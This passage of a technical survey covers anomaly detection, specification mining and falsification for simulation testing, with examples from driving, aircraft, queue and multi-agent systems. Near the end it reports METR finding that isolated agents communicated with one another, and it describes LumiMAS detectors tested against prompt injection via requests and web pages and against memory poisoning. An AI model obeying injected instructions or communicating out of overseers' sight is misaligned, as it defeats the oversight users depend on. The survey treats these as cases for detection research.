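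According to Emmott and colleagues, anomalies make up between 1% and 10% of the data in most published experiments, while estimates for many security applications are around one in 100,000 or one in a million. A detector's precision can therefore be far higher in a published test than in use.

### Predicting crashes in a driving simulator

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of anomaly scores in simulation. Its tool, SelfOracle, is designed to warn that a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct camera images from normal, sunny driving, and SelfOracle raises an alarm if the average reconstruction error over the latest frames exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to the errors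 on normal images and chose the value exceeded by only 5% or 1% of that distribution. Conformal prediction does not require assuming the distribution's shape.

They ran 72 simulations with three driving networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and with rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night. SelfOracle had to raise the alarm more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the best-known of its autoencoders, a variational one:

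| Threshold | Recall | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Precision, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| top 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% recall with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the measured rate at that threshold was 4.6% in normal conditions. False alarms were more common in altered conditions because the autoencoder also reacted to weather that the car could handle. This is an example of benign novelty, meaning harmless behaviour that differs from the nominal traces.

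About 6% of the test windows in altered conditions preceded a crash or a departure from the road. If only one in 1,000 had done so, precision would have been 0.6% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

A detector could also rank windows well but have a poor threshold. A network that predicted the next image ranked the windows about as well as the variational autoencoder, but its gamma threshold was so high that the network caught only 10% of the failures. It raised no false alarms in normal conditions.

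SelfOracle's warnings six seconds ahead were almost as accurate as its later ones. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be partly because conditions on the tracks worsened gradually. SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than an approaching crash.

According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it uses only the camera images and no information from inside the driving network. A later tool, ThirdEye, computes its score from the network's internal information. The 2024 paper instead measures the driving network's uncertainty about its output, and compares this approach with both tools.

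### Benchmarks that were too easy

Most comparisons of detectors use public collections of recordings with labelled anomalies. Wu and Keogh examined the most popular collections and found four flaws: trivial problems, far too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies concentrated near the end of the recordings. In the collection from Yahoo, a single line of code could solve 316 of 367 problems, or 86.1%. This shows how easy the problems are, although the line isn't a usable detector because Wu and Keogh fitted the numbers in it to each recording separately.

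The labels were unreliable as well. In one NASA recording, the signal freezes three times but only one freeze is labeled, so a detector that found all three would be penalized for two false alarms. A record of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that were just as unusual, including Independence Day and a street protest.

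Researchers also used "point adjustment", a scoring rule that overstates how well weak detectors perform. If a detector flags any moment of a long anomaly, it gets credit for detecting all of it. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* shows that random scores can look state-of-the-art under this rule.

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tried to fix these problems with a new benchmark, TSB-AD, which contains 1,070 checked recordings from 40 datasets. They used it to compare 40 detectors. They recommend a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and tolerates small timing errors. In one of their examples, a random score reached 0.73 out of 1 under point adjustment but 0.09 under the recommended measure.

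Sub-PCA performed best on recordings of a single variable. It rebuilds windows of readings from a few typical patterns, much like the one-number autoencoder for the queue. More than half of the top 12 methods on these recordings were statistical. On recordings of several variables, a simple convolutional network ranked first and another neural network second, ahead of ordinary PCA. Complex transformer networks generally did worse than simpler networks.

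### Whether deep detectors beat simple ones

Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict, partly because the studies use different tests. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a clear advantage for deep learning. On recordings from Amazon's cloud servers, a recurrent neural network reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.74, compared with 0.41 for a classical forecasting method. But these recordings belong to the Numenta collection, one of the collections that Wu and Keogh advised researchers to abandon.

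A review in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, that simpler methods consistently perform better when researchers use only the least problematic benchmarks and correct the evaluation.

Yugay and colleagues compared linear regression with 21 other detectors on six collections of single-variable recordings. Linear regression had the best average rank on all three of their measures. Two of those measures use point adjustment, and some of the collections are also on Wu and Keogh's list. On TSB-AD, linear regression ranked first for single-point anomalies but lower for longer ones. A multivariate variant ranked first on the multivariate recordings, where neural networks had led in 2024.

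The better detector depended on the type of anomaly. The neural detector KAN-AD scored 0.77 on whole events for anomalies in the shape of a signal, compared with 0.48 for linear regression, but the regression did slightly better on isolated spikes. Liu and Paparrizos had found that large pretrained forecasting networks also did best on point anomalies and struggled with long ones. Since these networks and the regression both predict the next value from recent ones, the kind of score may matter more here than the size of the model.

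Park and Kang's detector, PaAno, uses a small neural network to turn short windows into vectors. Training moves the vectors of windows that differ by a small time shift closer together. The anomaly score is the distance from a window's vector to the nearest stored vectors from normal data. PaAno achieved the best results on TSB-AD in their comparison, ahead of much larger networks. Its tolerance of small shifts would help with healthy runs that are slightly late, like the delayed version of trace A. But it also rescales every window to the same mean and spread, so a window covering the whole triple-load day would look identical to one covering an average day.

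On the archive that Wu and Keogh built to replace the flawed collections, three older deep detectors scored between 19 and 27.6, while DAMP, which looks for the window least like any other, scored 55.6. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) shows that autoencoders and similar deep reconstruction methods can do better on this archive than earlier results suggested. They are still slow, however. On TSB-AD, PCA typically took less than a second per recording, and the deep network TimesNet took about 100 times as long.

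Existing rankings don't show which detector to use on a new simulator. In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu, Lee and Paparrizos note that a detector that does well on one dataset may fail on another. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 ways of scoring detectors and concludes that it is still unclear which methods perform best. The benchmarks also differ from a simulation tester's task. Most test whether a detector can locate an unusual stretch in a long recording, and only seven of TSB-AD's recordings come from its simulated system, which has 200 deliberately injected anomalies.

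A sensible start is a method that needs little compute and scores whole windows, such as PCA or nearest-neighbour distance, because deadlocks and overloads last for many readings. A neural network is worth the extra compute if it catches more of the tester's own known failures at the same false-alarm rate.

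## Using a mined formula or an anomaly score to steer the search

A falsifier tries to make the robustness of a mined formula negative, just as it does for a hand-written one. For an anomaly score s with an alarm threshold c, it can minimise c − s, which is negative exactly when the score raises an alarm.

These objectives can lead the search in different directions. In the queue example, a falsifier given the mined rule G(q ≤ 8) searches for ever higher backlogs, so it moves towards the runaway trace. A program that maximises the reconstruction error searches for a backlog that rises and falls in an unusual pattern. It would not favour the triple load, whose backlog reaches 21, because that trace's error is zero.

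### A learned definition in the stress-testing reward

Adaptive stress testing (AST) also considers how likely a run is. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the search program receives these rewards:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in the failure set E.
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where the miss distance d measures how close the run came to one.
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of the disturbance x in state s.

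Adding log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the last reward favours likely runs. The miss distance speeds up the search by showing which of two unsuccessful runs came closer to failing. If no such measure exists, the user can set a large fixed penalty instead.

Suppose a burst of jobs arrives at each of the queue's five steps with probability 0.1, and two bursts push the backlog to nine, which violates G(q ≤ 8). A run with two bursts has a log-likelihood of −4.9 and a run with three has −7.1, so the run with two scores higher. A run with no bursts and a peak backlog of six has a log-likelihood of −0.5 and a miss distance of 3, for a total of −3.5. If R_E were zero, this harmless run would score higher than both failures. With R_E = 100, the run with two bursts scores far higher than the harmless run.

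Koren and colleagues give a more general version. A run that ends in failure receives 0 at its last step, and a run that reaches the time limit receives −α − βf(s), where α is a large penalty and f is an optional distance measure with weight β. Every other step receives −g(a) − ηh(s), where g(a) rises as the disturbance a becomes less likely, and h provides optional guidance during the run, with weight η.

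A learned definition can replace several parts of this reward. E can contain the runs that violate a mined formula or whose anomaly score s exceeds the threshold c. The distance f can be the formula's remaining robustness or the shortfall c − s. For guidance before the run ends, h can be the negative of the anomaly score so far. Because E is a set of states and a formula such as `F falls` concerns a whole trace, the simulator's state has to record whether the backlog has fallen yet.

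This reward does not depend on how bad a failure is. Once the program has found a failure, it only searches for a likelier one. If the mined formula is tight, the likeliest violation may well be harmless, such as a busy day on which the backlog reaches nine and then drains. A falsifier that kept lowering the robustness would move on towards the runaway trace, but it might also choose inputs that almost never occur.

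### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues' aircraft tests show what the search can do with a reliable definition of failure. They defined the set E by hand as near mid-air collisions, and used the distance between the aircraft at their closest point as the miss distance. The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state was inaccessible. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and replayed a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier point. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and explores the promising branches more often.

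The program searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data, and found a near collision in 18 of them. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, it found a near collision in 25. For the other encounters, nobody knows whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found no near collisions.

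In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond to an instruction, which made the instruction wrong by the time they followed it. In some three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to hold the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that this was a known flaw in coordinating aircraft pair by pair, and that they were working on it.

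Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handles and another does not. The program ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators with the same seeds, and was rewarded for a failure in one simulator and a safe outcome in the other. It kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When the roles were reversed, 39 runs contained a near collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

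The same design could help with a learned definition of failure. If a new version of the queue software violates a mined rule on inputs that the old version handles normally, unusual inputs alone cannot explain the violation. But the comparison would miss any failure that both versions share.

### Flat scores and hidden clauses

A formula can define failure correctly and still give the search little guidance. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) gives an example for the car transmission. To violate the requirement, the car has to exceed 50 miles per hour in the first ten seconds, be in first gear at some point in the next ten, and be in fourth gear at some point in the last ten. Small changes to the throttle or brake often leave the gears unchanged, so the robustness is constant over large regions of the input space. CMA-ES,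 a widely used optimiser that repeatedly samples inputs and shifts its sampling towards the best ones, found no violation in ten runs of up to 2,500 simulations each.

Joining clauses with "and" can also make a failure harder to find. For a requirement on engine speed, CMA-ES found a violation in 12 of 50 runs. Ernst and Fejlek then added a clause about the car's speed. The same inputs still violated the requirement, but CMA-ES found none of them in 50 runs.

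The queue example shows how this happens. Suppose a program has mined both G(q ≤ 8) and F(q ≥ 6) from the nominal traces and joined them with "and". For a run whose backlog peaks at p, the robustness is

min(8 − p, p − 6).

This is highest at p = 7 and falls on both sides. A local search that starts from a run with a peak of six will therefore lower the peak and end at a quiet day instead of an overload. Mined formulas often consist of several clauses joined with "and". A tester can avoid the problem by searching for a violation of each clause separately, since breaking one clause breaks the whole formula. This does not work for clauses joined with "or", which must all fail in the same run.

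### Exploiting a detector

An anomaly detector learns from nominal traces, so its scores are most informative near them, but a search for the highest score moves away from them. For example, if the queue stays empty until 20 jobs arrive just before the last reading, the trace is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20. Its reconstruction error is 382, compared with 271.5 for the runaway trace, although the agents have had no chance to process the jobs. A search that maximises this score would choose the late burst over the real overload.

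Other detectors, such as the one-class support vector machine, have scores that level off far from the nominal traces, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) addresses a similar weakness in a different kind of learned model. Its tool, FlexiFal, trains a neural network to imitate the system under test and searches the network for violations. Because the imitation is imperfect, some of the inputs it finds break the requirement only in the network, so FlexiFal runs each one on the real system. If the violation is spurious, FlexiFal adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again.

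Someone testing an anomaly detector has no such automatic check. Rerunning the queue simulator would confirm that 20 jobs arrived late, but it wouldn't show whether that matters.

### Why the false-alarm guarantee lapses

Conformal prediction's limit on false alarms no longer holds once a search program chooses each input in light of earlier scores.

Keeping only the highest score from many runs can produce a false alarm even when the runs are chosen at random. Suppose a threshold raises an alarm on exactly 5% of harmless runs. If a tester draws 100 independent harmless runs, the chance that the highest score exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A search that aims for high scores can reach a false alarm in fewer runs. An alarm at the end of a search is therefore weak evidence of a failure, although the same alarm on a single random run might deserve attention.

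A tester could restore a guarantee by calibrating whole searches instead of single runs. The tester would run 19 independent searches on an accepted version of the system and record the highest score from each. If a new version behaves just like the old one, a twentieth search, run on the new version, has at most a 5% chance of finding a score above all 19. This takes 20 times as much computing as a single search, and a higher score would show only that the system's behaviour has changed, not that it has become worse.

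### Keeping the search near realistic runs

AST's log-likelihood term penalises extreme inputs, so it would lower the late burst's total reward if such bursts are rare. But this protection depends on how accurate the probability model is. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive, so these manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than the model predicted.

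Another approach is to trust a learned score less where it is uncertain. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label moments in simulated highway driving as dangerous or not, and trained a neural network on the labels. The network gives slightly different answers each time it evaluates the same moment. If μ is the average predicted danger and σ² the variance of the predictions, the AST program receives

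(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h(s)

at each step before the end. The constant β sets the classifier's weight, and h is a simple measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. When the predictions agree, the classifier dominates, and when they vary, the simple measure counts for more.

The program controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and looked for collisions. Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the runs by a separate set of rules for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21% with the simple measure to 32% with the classifier. This doesn't show how much the variance weighting contributed, because the baseline didn't use the classifier. The weighting also fails if the network gives consistent but wrong answers in unfamiliar situations.

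Ensembles similarly use disagreement between several models as a warning, and a tester can apply this to simulators as well as detectors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) scores a lane-keeping system in each simulator by the car's distance from the centre of its lane. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be a quirk of that simulator. Comparing simulators would not expose a type of failure that the detector misses, because the detector would miss it in all of them.

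### Anomaly scores in recent driving tests

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an anomaly score helps a search find real failures. Its tool, Foresee, starts with a simulation in which nothing went wrong. It projects the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians to find near misses, cuts out a short scene around each one, and runs variations of that scene to look for a collision. For comparison, Naziri and colleagues also chose scenes at random and, separately, with SelfOracle, the autoencoder-based tool that scores how unusual camera images are.

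Foresee exposed 38.09% more failures than SelfOracle and 128.70% more than random choice, so SelfOracle exposed about 66% more than random choice. SelfOracle's anomaly score was therefore useful, but Foresee's forecast, based on positions and speeds, was better. This makes sense because the failures were collisions and the forecast measures how close the vehicles come to colliding.

Foresee limits its changes to keep the scenes realistic. It may swap the nearest car for another car but not for a pedestrian, and the replacement has to fit into the gap. It may also give the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the full range that the simulator accepts. The simulator can run the resulting scene, but a human driver might not steer that way.

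In these experiments, the anomaly score only guides the search, which counts as successful when it finds a collision. *SimFusion* (2026) also uses a trained predictor in its search loop, but its objective is still the distance to violating a stated requirement, such as the smallest gap between the car and other road users. Neither study tests a search that maximises an anomaly score with no other definition of failure. The 66% advantage therefore doesn't show how such a search would perform on failures that nobody has defined.

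### Searching for exceptions to mined rules

A search can also improve a mined specification by looking for correct behaviour that breaks it. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, do this for Java classes with a tool called DICE. It works in three stages:

1. It mines LTL rules about pairs of method calls from the traces of existing tests. A rule might require one call always to come before another.
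2. It searches for new tests that break these rules, and discards every rule it manages to break.
3. It uses the old and new traces, together with the surviving rules, to build a finite automaton, a diagram of states and permitted calls.

For example, the existing tests of a data structure might suggest the rule that `isEmpty` returns false only after a successful call to `push`. A new test can break this rule by adding items with `pushAll`, a method the existing tests never used.

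An LTL rule is either true or false on a trace, which gives a search no slope. DICE therefore assigns each test a graded cost. If the rule is that b must come before a, the costs are:

| What the trace contains | Cost |
|---|---|
| a without an earlier b, which breaks the rule | 0 |
| b and then a, which supports the rule | 0.33 |
| only one of the two calls, without breaking the rule | 0.66 |
| neither call | 1 |

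A trace that supports the rule counts as close to breaking it, because removing b may be enough. DICE uses a modified version of the test generator Evosuite to evolve tests that come closer to breaking the rules. Since no test can break a true rule, DICE abandons a rule after 100 rounds without success, and restarts if it is no longer making progress on any rule.

Kang and Lo compared mined automata with correct ones for 11 Java classes. They measured precision, the share of call sequences from the mined automaton that the correct one accepts, and recall, the share of correct sequences that the mined one accepts. DICE's F-measure, which combines the two, averaged 87.8 out of 100. DSM, which trains a neural network on traces from random tests, averaged 68.4, and Tautoko, another miner that generates tests, averaged 53.2. DICE found a perfect automaton for four classes but scored only 29.2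 on ArrayList.

Much of this advantage came from other parts of DICE. With tests from the ordinary version of Evosuite, its automata still scored 84.1, and the difference was statistically significant for only four classes. The directed search helped more with eliminating false rules. Kang and Lo gave both versions every possible rule for three classes, including an average of 622 false rules per class. The directed search left 42 of these, compared with 186 for ordinary Evosuite.

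They also used the automata for fuzzing, which tests a program by sending it many varied inputs. A file-transfer (FTP) server runs some of its code only after receiving a particular sequence of messages. In 24 hours, a fuzzer that started with DICE's automaton reached 69% of the server's lines of code. The original fuzzer reached 57% in 25 hours. With DSM's automaton, the fuzzer reached 62%, so the automaton's accuracy seems to matter. On a video-streaming server with fewer states, both DICE's version and the original reached 11%.

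DICE treats the counterexamples it finds as uncommon but correct use, whereas someone looking for failures would treat them as possible bugs. To support this assumption, it ignores any call that throws an exception, along with all later calls in that trace, and discards tests that leave files or network connections open. These filters are sensible for mature library classes, but a bug that silently returns a wrong answer would pass both, and DICE would then include the faulty behaviour in its specification.

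### Reviewing what the search finds

The same violation can therefore be a reason to change the rule or to fix the system, and someone has to decide which. A search can return hundreds of variations on one event, so it helps to group them before deciding. *Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicate driving failures by measuring the distance between their traces. Its distance threshold comes from about 100 scenarios that people sorted into similar and distinct ones. Lee and colleagues grouped their near collisions by hand.

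For each group, a reviewer needs enough information to understand and repeat the run. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) records the scenario, the violation, the trace, and any evidence about the cause, such as logs or notes from manual inspection. It then generates variations of the scenario that are meant to preserve the cause while changing, for example, the weather or the other vehicles. If the failure persists in these variations, it is less likely to depend on one exact set of inputs.

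In the queue example, the reviewer might reach these verdicts:

| What the search found | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The backlog climbs to 18 | failure | Label the trace as faulty, keep the rule and fix the system |
| The backlog peaks at 9 and drains | harmless | Add the trace to the nominal set and fit the rule again |
| 20 jobs arrive just before the last reading | unclear, because the run ended too early | Extend the run before deciding |

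If the reviewer cannot classify the trace even after a longer run, it should stay out of both training sets. Adding it to the nominal set could hide a failure, as in the refitting loop of Jin and colleagues, while labelling it faulty could cause the retrained rule or detector to reject normal behaviour. After each retraining, the tester also needs to check the new rule or detector against the confirmed failures, in case it now accepts some of them.

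### Searching without a definition of failure

A program can also collect as many different behaviours as possible and check them for failures later. Ernst and Fejlek's method, Output Space Exploration, stores every run. In each round, it picks up to three random target points, each a time and an output value, such as a speed of 70 after 12 seconds. It finds the stored run that passes closest to these targets, randomly changes that run's inputs, simulates the system with the changed inputs, and stores the new run.

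Choosing the run closest to a target favours unusual runs, because a run with few neighbours is the closest to many possible targets. The program also picks some targets slightly outside the range it has seen, which widens the search. Using several points at once helps it find particular sequences, such as a speed that rises, falls and rises again.

Ernst and Fejlek tested the method on 40 requirements for the car transmission, with ten attempts at each. The exploration program did not use the requirements to choose its inputs, so a single set of 10,000 simulations served for all 40. The optimisers, which minimise robustness, ran separately for each requirement with up to 2,500 simulations:

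| Method | Violations found (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Output Space Exploration | 385 |
| Hill climbing on robustness | 382 |
| CMA-ES on robustness | 367 |
| Random inputs, favouring simple ones | 359 |
| Uniformly random inputs | 237 |

Hill climbing used about 12,700 simulations on average to work through all 40 requirements, so the total number of simulations was similar. On a model of five cars following one another, exploration found 175 of 180 violations and hill climbing found 129. But random sampling that favoured simple inputs found 179, which suggests that many of these failures need only a simple input.

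The methods also succeed on different requirements. Exploration succeeded in nine of ten attempts on the speed and gear requirement where CMA-ES failed. Another requirement limits the car's speed in its first ten seconds if the engine stays below 2,700 revolutions per minute. On that requirement, hill climbing succeeded every time and exploration only three times.

Ernst and Fejlek could count violations because they already had the 40 requirements. Without requirements, a tester would have 10,000 varied traces with no pass or fail verdicts. A mined formula or an anomaly score could rank these traces for review, and the tester could recheck the whole library after each change to the formula without running new simulations.

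Someone also has to choose which outputs to explore. In a separate comparison with one target point at a time, exploring the car's speed exposed 376 of the 400 violations, while exploring only the gear exposed 339.

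## Traces from populations of interacting agents

Every run of the car transmission records the same few outputs, such as speed and gear. A simulation of many agents has no such fixed list. Agents join and leave, so one trace may contain four sets of signals and the next forty. The numbering of the agents is also usually arbitrary, and ten agents can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways. A detector that compares agent 1 in one run only with agent 1 in other runs could classify the same run as normal under one numbering and anomalous under another.

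Agents built on language models also send messages and make tool calls, which run other programs such as a web search or a database query, so much of the trace is text. The failure may belong to the group rather than to any single agent, as it did when the philosophers deadlocked.

### What each representation hides

Someone has to decide how to represent such a trace before a program can mine a formula or compute a score from it. Suppose four agents share the queue and three of them are waiting. In a healthy run, agent 1 waits for agent 2, agent 2 for agent 3, and agent 3 for agent 4, which is working. In a deadlock, agents 1 and 2 wait as before, but agent 3 waits for agent 1, and agent 4 has nothing to do. The number of waiting agents is 3 in both runs, and the backlog can be 3 in both as well, but in the deadlock the links between waiting agents form a closed loop.

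| Representation | What it keeps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Population statistics | totals, averages and how they change | who waits for whom, and one starved agent among many busy ones |
| Interaction graph | links between agents and tools | what the messages mean, and their order if the graph merges many moments |
| Event log | the order of reads, writes and tool calls | whether a message is true or sensible |
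| Text embeddings | roughly what each message is about | timing, tool use and often exact names and numbers |

A text embedding is a list of numbers computed by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Averages are the easiest to misread. If nine agents finish ten jobs each and the tenth finishes none, the average is nine, the same as if all ten had finished nine each. An interaction graph would show that the tenth agent never received a job. It can also show links that should not exist. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

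Some failures show up only in the order of events. Suppose a shared record shows three jobs waiting. Agents 1 and 2 both read it, each adds a job, and each writes back "four". The record should show five, so one job has been lost. A backlog of four looks healthy, and each message makes sense on its own. *S-Bus* (2026) calls this a structural race condition, in which two agents read the same version of a record and both save changes based on that version without rereading it after the first save. A program can detect this from the event log without understanding the text, but it cannot tell from the log whether the final record still makes sense.

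### Formulas over counts, distances and patterns

Ordinary STL can constrain a total such as the backlog. *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (Xu and Julius, 2016) puts one formula inside another to constrain how many agents behave in a certain way. The inner formula φ describes a single agent, and n(φ) is the number of agents that satisfy it at a given time. The outer formula is an ordinary STL formula over n(φ), so relabeling the agents doesn't change whether it holds.

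For the queue, the inner formula could be

φ = has a job → F_[0,2](finishes it),

which means that an agent with a job finishes it within two readings. An agent without a job satisfies φ automatically. The outer formula could be G_[0,3](n(φ) ≥ 2). In the deadlock, only the idle agent 4 satisfies φ, so n(φ) = 1 and the robustness is 1 − 2 = −1. If all four agents are idle on the quiet day, n(φ) = 4 and the robustness is +2. This formula catches the deadlock without flagging the slow day, which no threshold on the backlog's peak managed. But it needs a trace that records which agent holds which job.

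Xu and Julius learn both formulas from recorded movements and apply the method to a football match. The user supplies a template for the inner formula, such as "do this, then that". The program looks for parameters with which many agents satisfy the formula often and in steady numbers, then divides the agents into subgroups and fits the outer formula. The user also has to name regions of interest, because steadiness and frequency alone would favour empty statements such as "the player is somewhere on the pitch".

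Other logics describe where things happen. Spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL) adds operators for moving along the links of a graph. "Reach" means that a route leads from here to a place with some property, through places that all have another property. "Escape" means that a route leads far enough away without leaving places of a given kind. "Somewhere" follows from "reach", as in

G_[0,3 h] somewhere_[0,1 km](bikes > 10),

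which says of a bicycle-hire station that, for the next three hours, some station within a kilometre always has more than ten bikes.

*Mining Interpretable Spatio-temporal Logic Properties for Spatially Distributed Systems* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Nenzi, 2021) fitted templates of this kind to data from Edinburgh's bike-hire stations. The program found the tight parameter values for each station by binary search, grouped stations with similar values, and wrote a formula for each group. In one group, users waited a long time for a bike and no nearby station had any. These stations turned out to be far from the others. The data was unlabelled, so people still had to decide whether this group was a problem.

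The user also has to choose the graph's links, and the choice affects the formula. When Mohammadinejad and colleagues linked every station to every other, the program did not finish in 30 minutes. Linking only nearby stations took 934 seconds but left 17 stations with no links. The shortest network that connects everything took 519 seconds, but two neighbouring stations can appear far apart in it because the only route between them is a long detour. The researchers settled on this network plus a direct link wherever the detour was too long, which took 682 seconds.

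A third approach treats the whole population as a picture. *Learning Spatio-Temporal Specifications for Dynamical Systems* (Alsalehi, Aasi and colleagues, 2022) simulated two chemicals that react and spread over a 32 × 32 grid, forming spots and other patterns. It used 25,000 runs of about 60 pictures each. An image-recognition network turned each picture into a list of features, and a clustering program sorted the pictures into six kinds of pattern. For each kind, a support vector machine learned a function that is positive if a picture shows that pattern and negative if it doesn't. These functions turned each run into six ordinary signals, from which a decision-tree program could learn STL formulas.

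One branch of a learned formula reads

G_[19,49](h₁ ≤ −4.0) ∧ G_[36,47](h₂ > 3.1).

The formula requires pattern 1 to be clearly absent from time 19 to 49 and pattern 2 to be clearly present from time 36 to 47. Suppose that in some run, h₁ never rises above −4.6 and h₂ never falls below 3.3 during their respective intervals. The margins are 0.6 and 0.2, so the robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.2. The formula doesn't refer to individual grid cells, and no single cell could satisfy or violate it.

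Alsalehi and colleagues used another clustering program to sort the runs into three classes, then learned a formula for each class. On held-out runs, the formulas were right 99.7%, 88.1% and 99.2% of the time. These figures measure how well the formulas reproduce the program's grouping, which may have nothing to do with failure.

### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

It is often easy to tell that a language-model agent has failed a task but hard to tell where it went wrong. A run can last hundreds of steps, and later steps may partly make up for an early mistake. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one-class learning to find the faulty steps, training a program called OAT only on successful runs.

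OAT represents each step t by a vector h_t. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, processes the step, and OAT averages the model's internal activations and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then draws a smooth curve X through the vectors of the whole run, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A small neural network f describes how a hidden state z moves along with the curve:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v).

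From z, OAT computes ĥ_t, the vector it would expect at step t of a successful run. The step's anomaly score is the squared distance

e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖².

The state z depends on both the starting task and the curve of the actual run, so OAT can allow for several ways to succeed at a task instead of expecting a single course. Another small network, the gate, weakens the curve's influence when the run moves in ways unlike the training runs.

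Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a single agent uses tools, and trained OAT on 80% of them. They tested it on 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs, whose faulty steps they had marked by hand, and on 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection in which several agents work together. The failures in both sets arose in the agents' own work.

| Method | F1, single-agent runs | F1, multi-agent runs |
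|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4o, asked to find the errors | 0.212 | 0.151 |
| GPT-5, asked to find the errors | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.411 | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | – |
| OAT, three highest scores | 0.420 | 0.225 |
| OAT, conformal threshold | 0.435 | 0.211 |

The paper reports that OAT beats language models with no special training by 20 points of F1 on the single-agent runs and 7 on the multi-agent runs. On the single-agent runs, those models did no better than a random guess. OAT beats the two classical detectors, which score each step separately, by only 2.4 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning what successful steps look like, and little from modelling how one step leads to the next.

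The multi-agent result also needs careful interpretation. Each run is labeled with one decisive error, and OAT's three highest-scoring steps included it in 45.1% of runs. A single random guess found it in 13.7%, so three would find it in about 41%. OAT did better at ranking all the steps, placing a faulty step above a sound one about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5 and 50% for chance. Much of this performance came from the gate. OAT also adjusted its vectors to the overall statistics of the Who&When runs before the test, without using their labels.

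OAT scores a run in about 7 to 16 milliseconds, or roughly a second if the language model first has to process the text, while GPT-5 took nearly 40 seconds. However, OAT's score as defined applies to a finished run, because it rescales time by the total number of steps.

### Detectors tested on planted faults

Natural failures are slow to collect and label, so most tests of such detectors use faults that the researchers created. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on more than 2,000 normal runs of each of several multi-agent applications, such as a trip planner. One autoencoder received measurements such as running time, text length and the number of tool calls. A second received embeddings of what the agents wrote, and a third combined the compressed outputs of the other two.

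The researchers attacked the agents by putting malicious instructions in the user's request or on a web page, or false information in the agents' memory. They also built two applications to provoke hallucinations (invented facts) and biased answers. None of these faults arose in ordinary use. For comparison, they tested LogBERT, an existing detector that analyzes the sequence of logged events. The table gives the share of test runs that each detector classified correctly. Half the runs were faulty, so guessing would score 50%.

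| Fault | Measurements | Text embeddings | Combined | Event sequence (LogBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (provoked) | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Bias (provoked) | 58.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 50.8% |
| Instructions in the request (injected) | 71.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 57.2% |
| Instructions on a web page (injected) | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 95.9% |
| False memory (injected) | 52.3% | 71.5% | 47.7% | 73.4% |

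The web-page attack made agents loop between addresses, which was detectable in every representation. False memories barely changed the running time or the text length, so the detector based on measurements did little better than guessing. Combining the measurements with text embeddings produced a detector that did worse than guessing, although the embeddings alone reached 71.5%.

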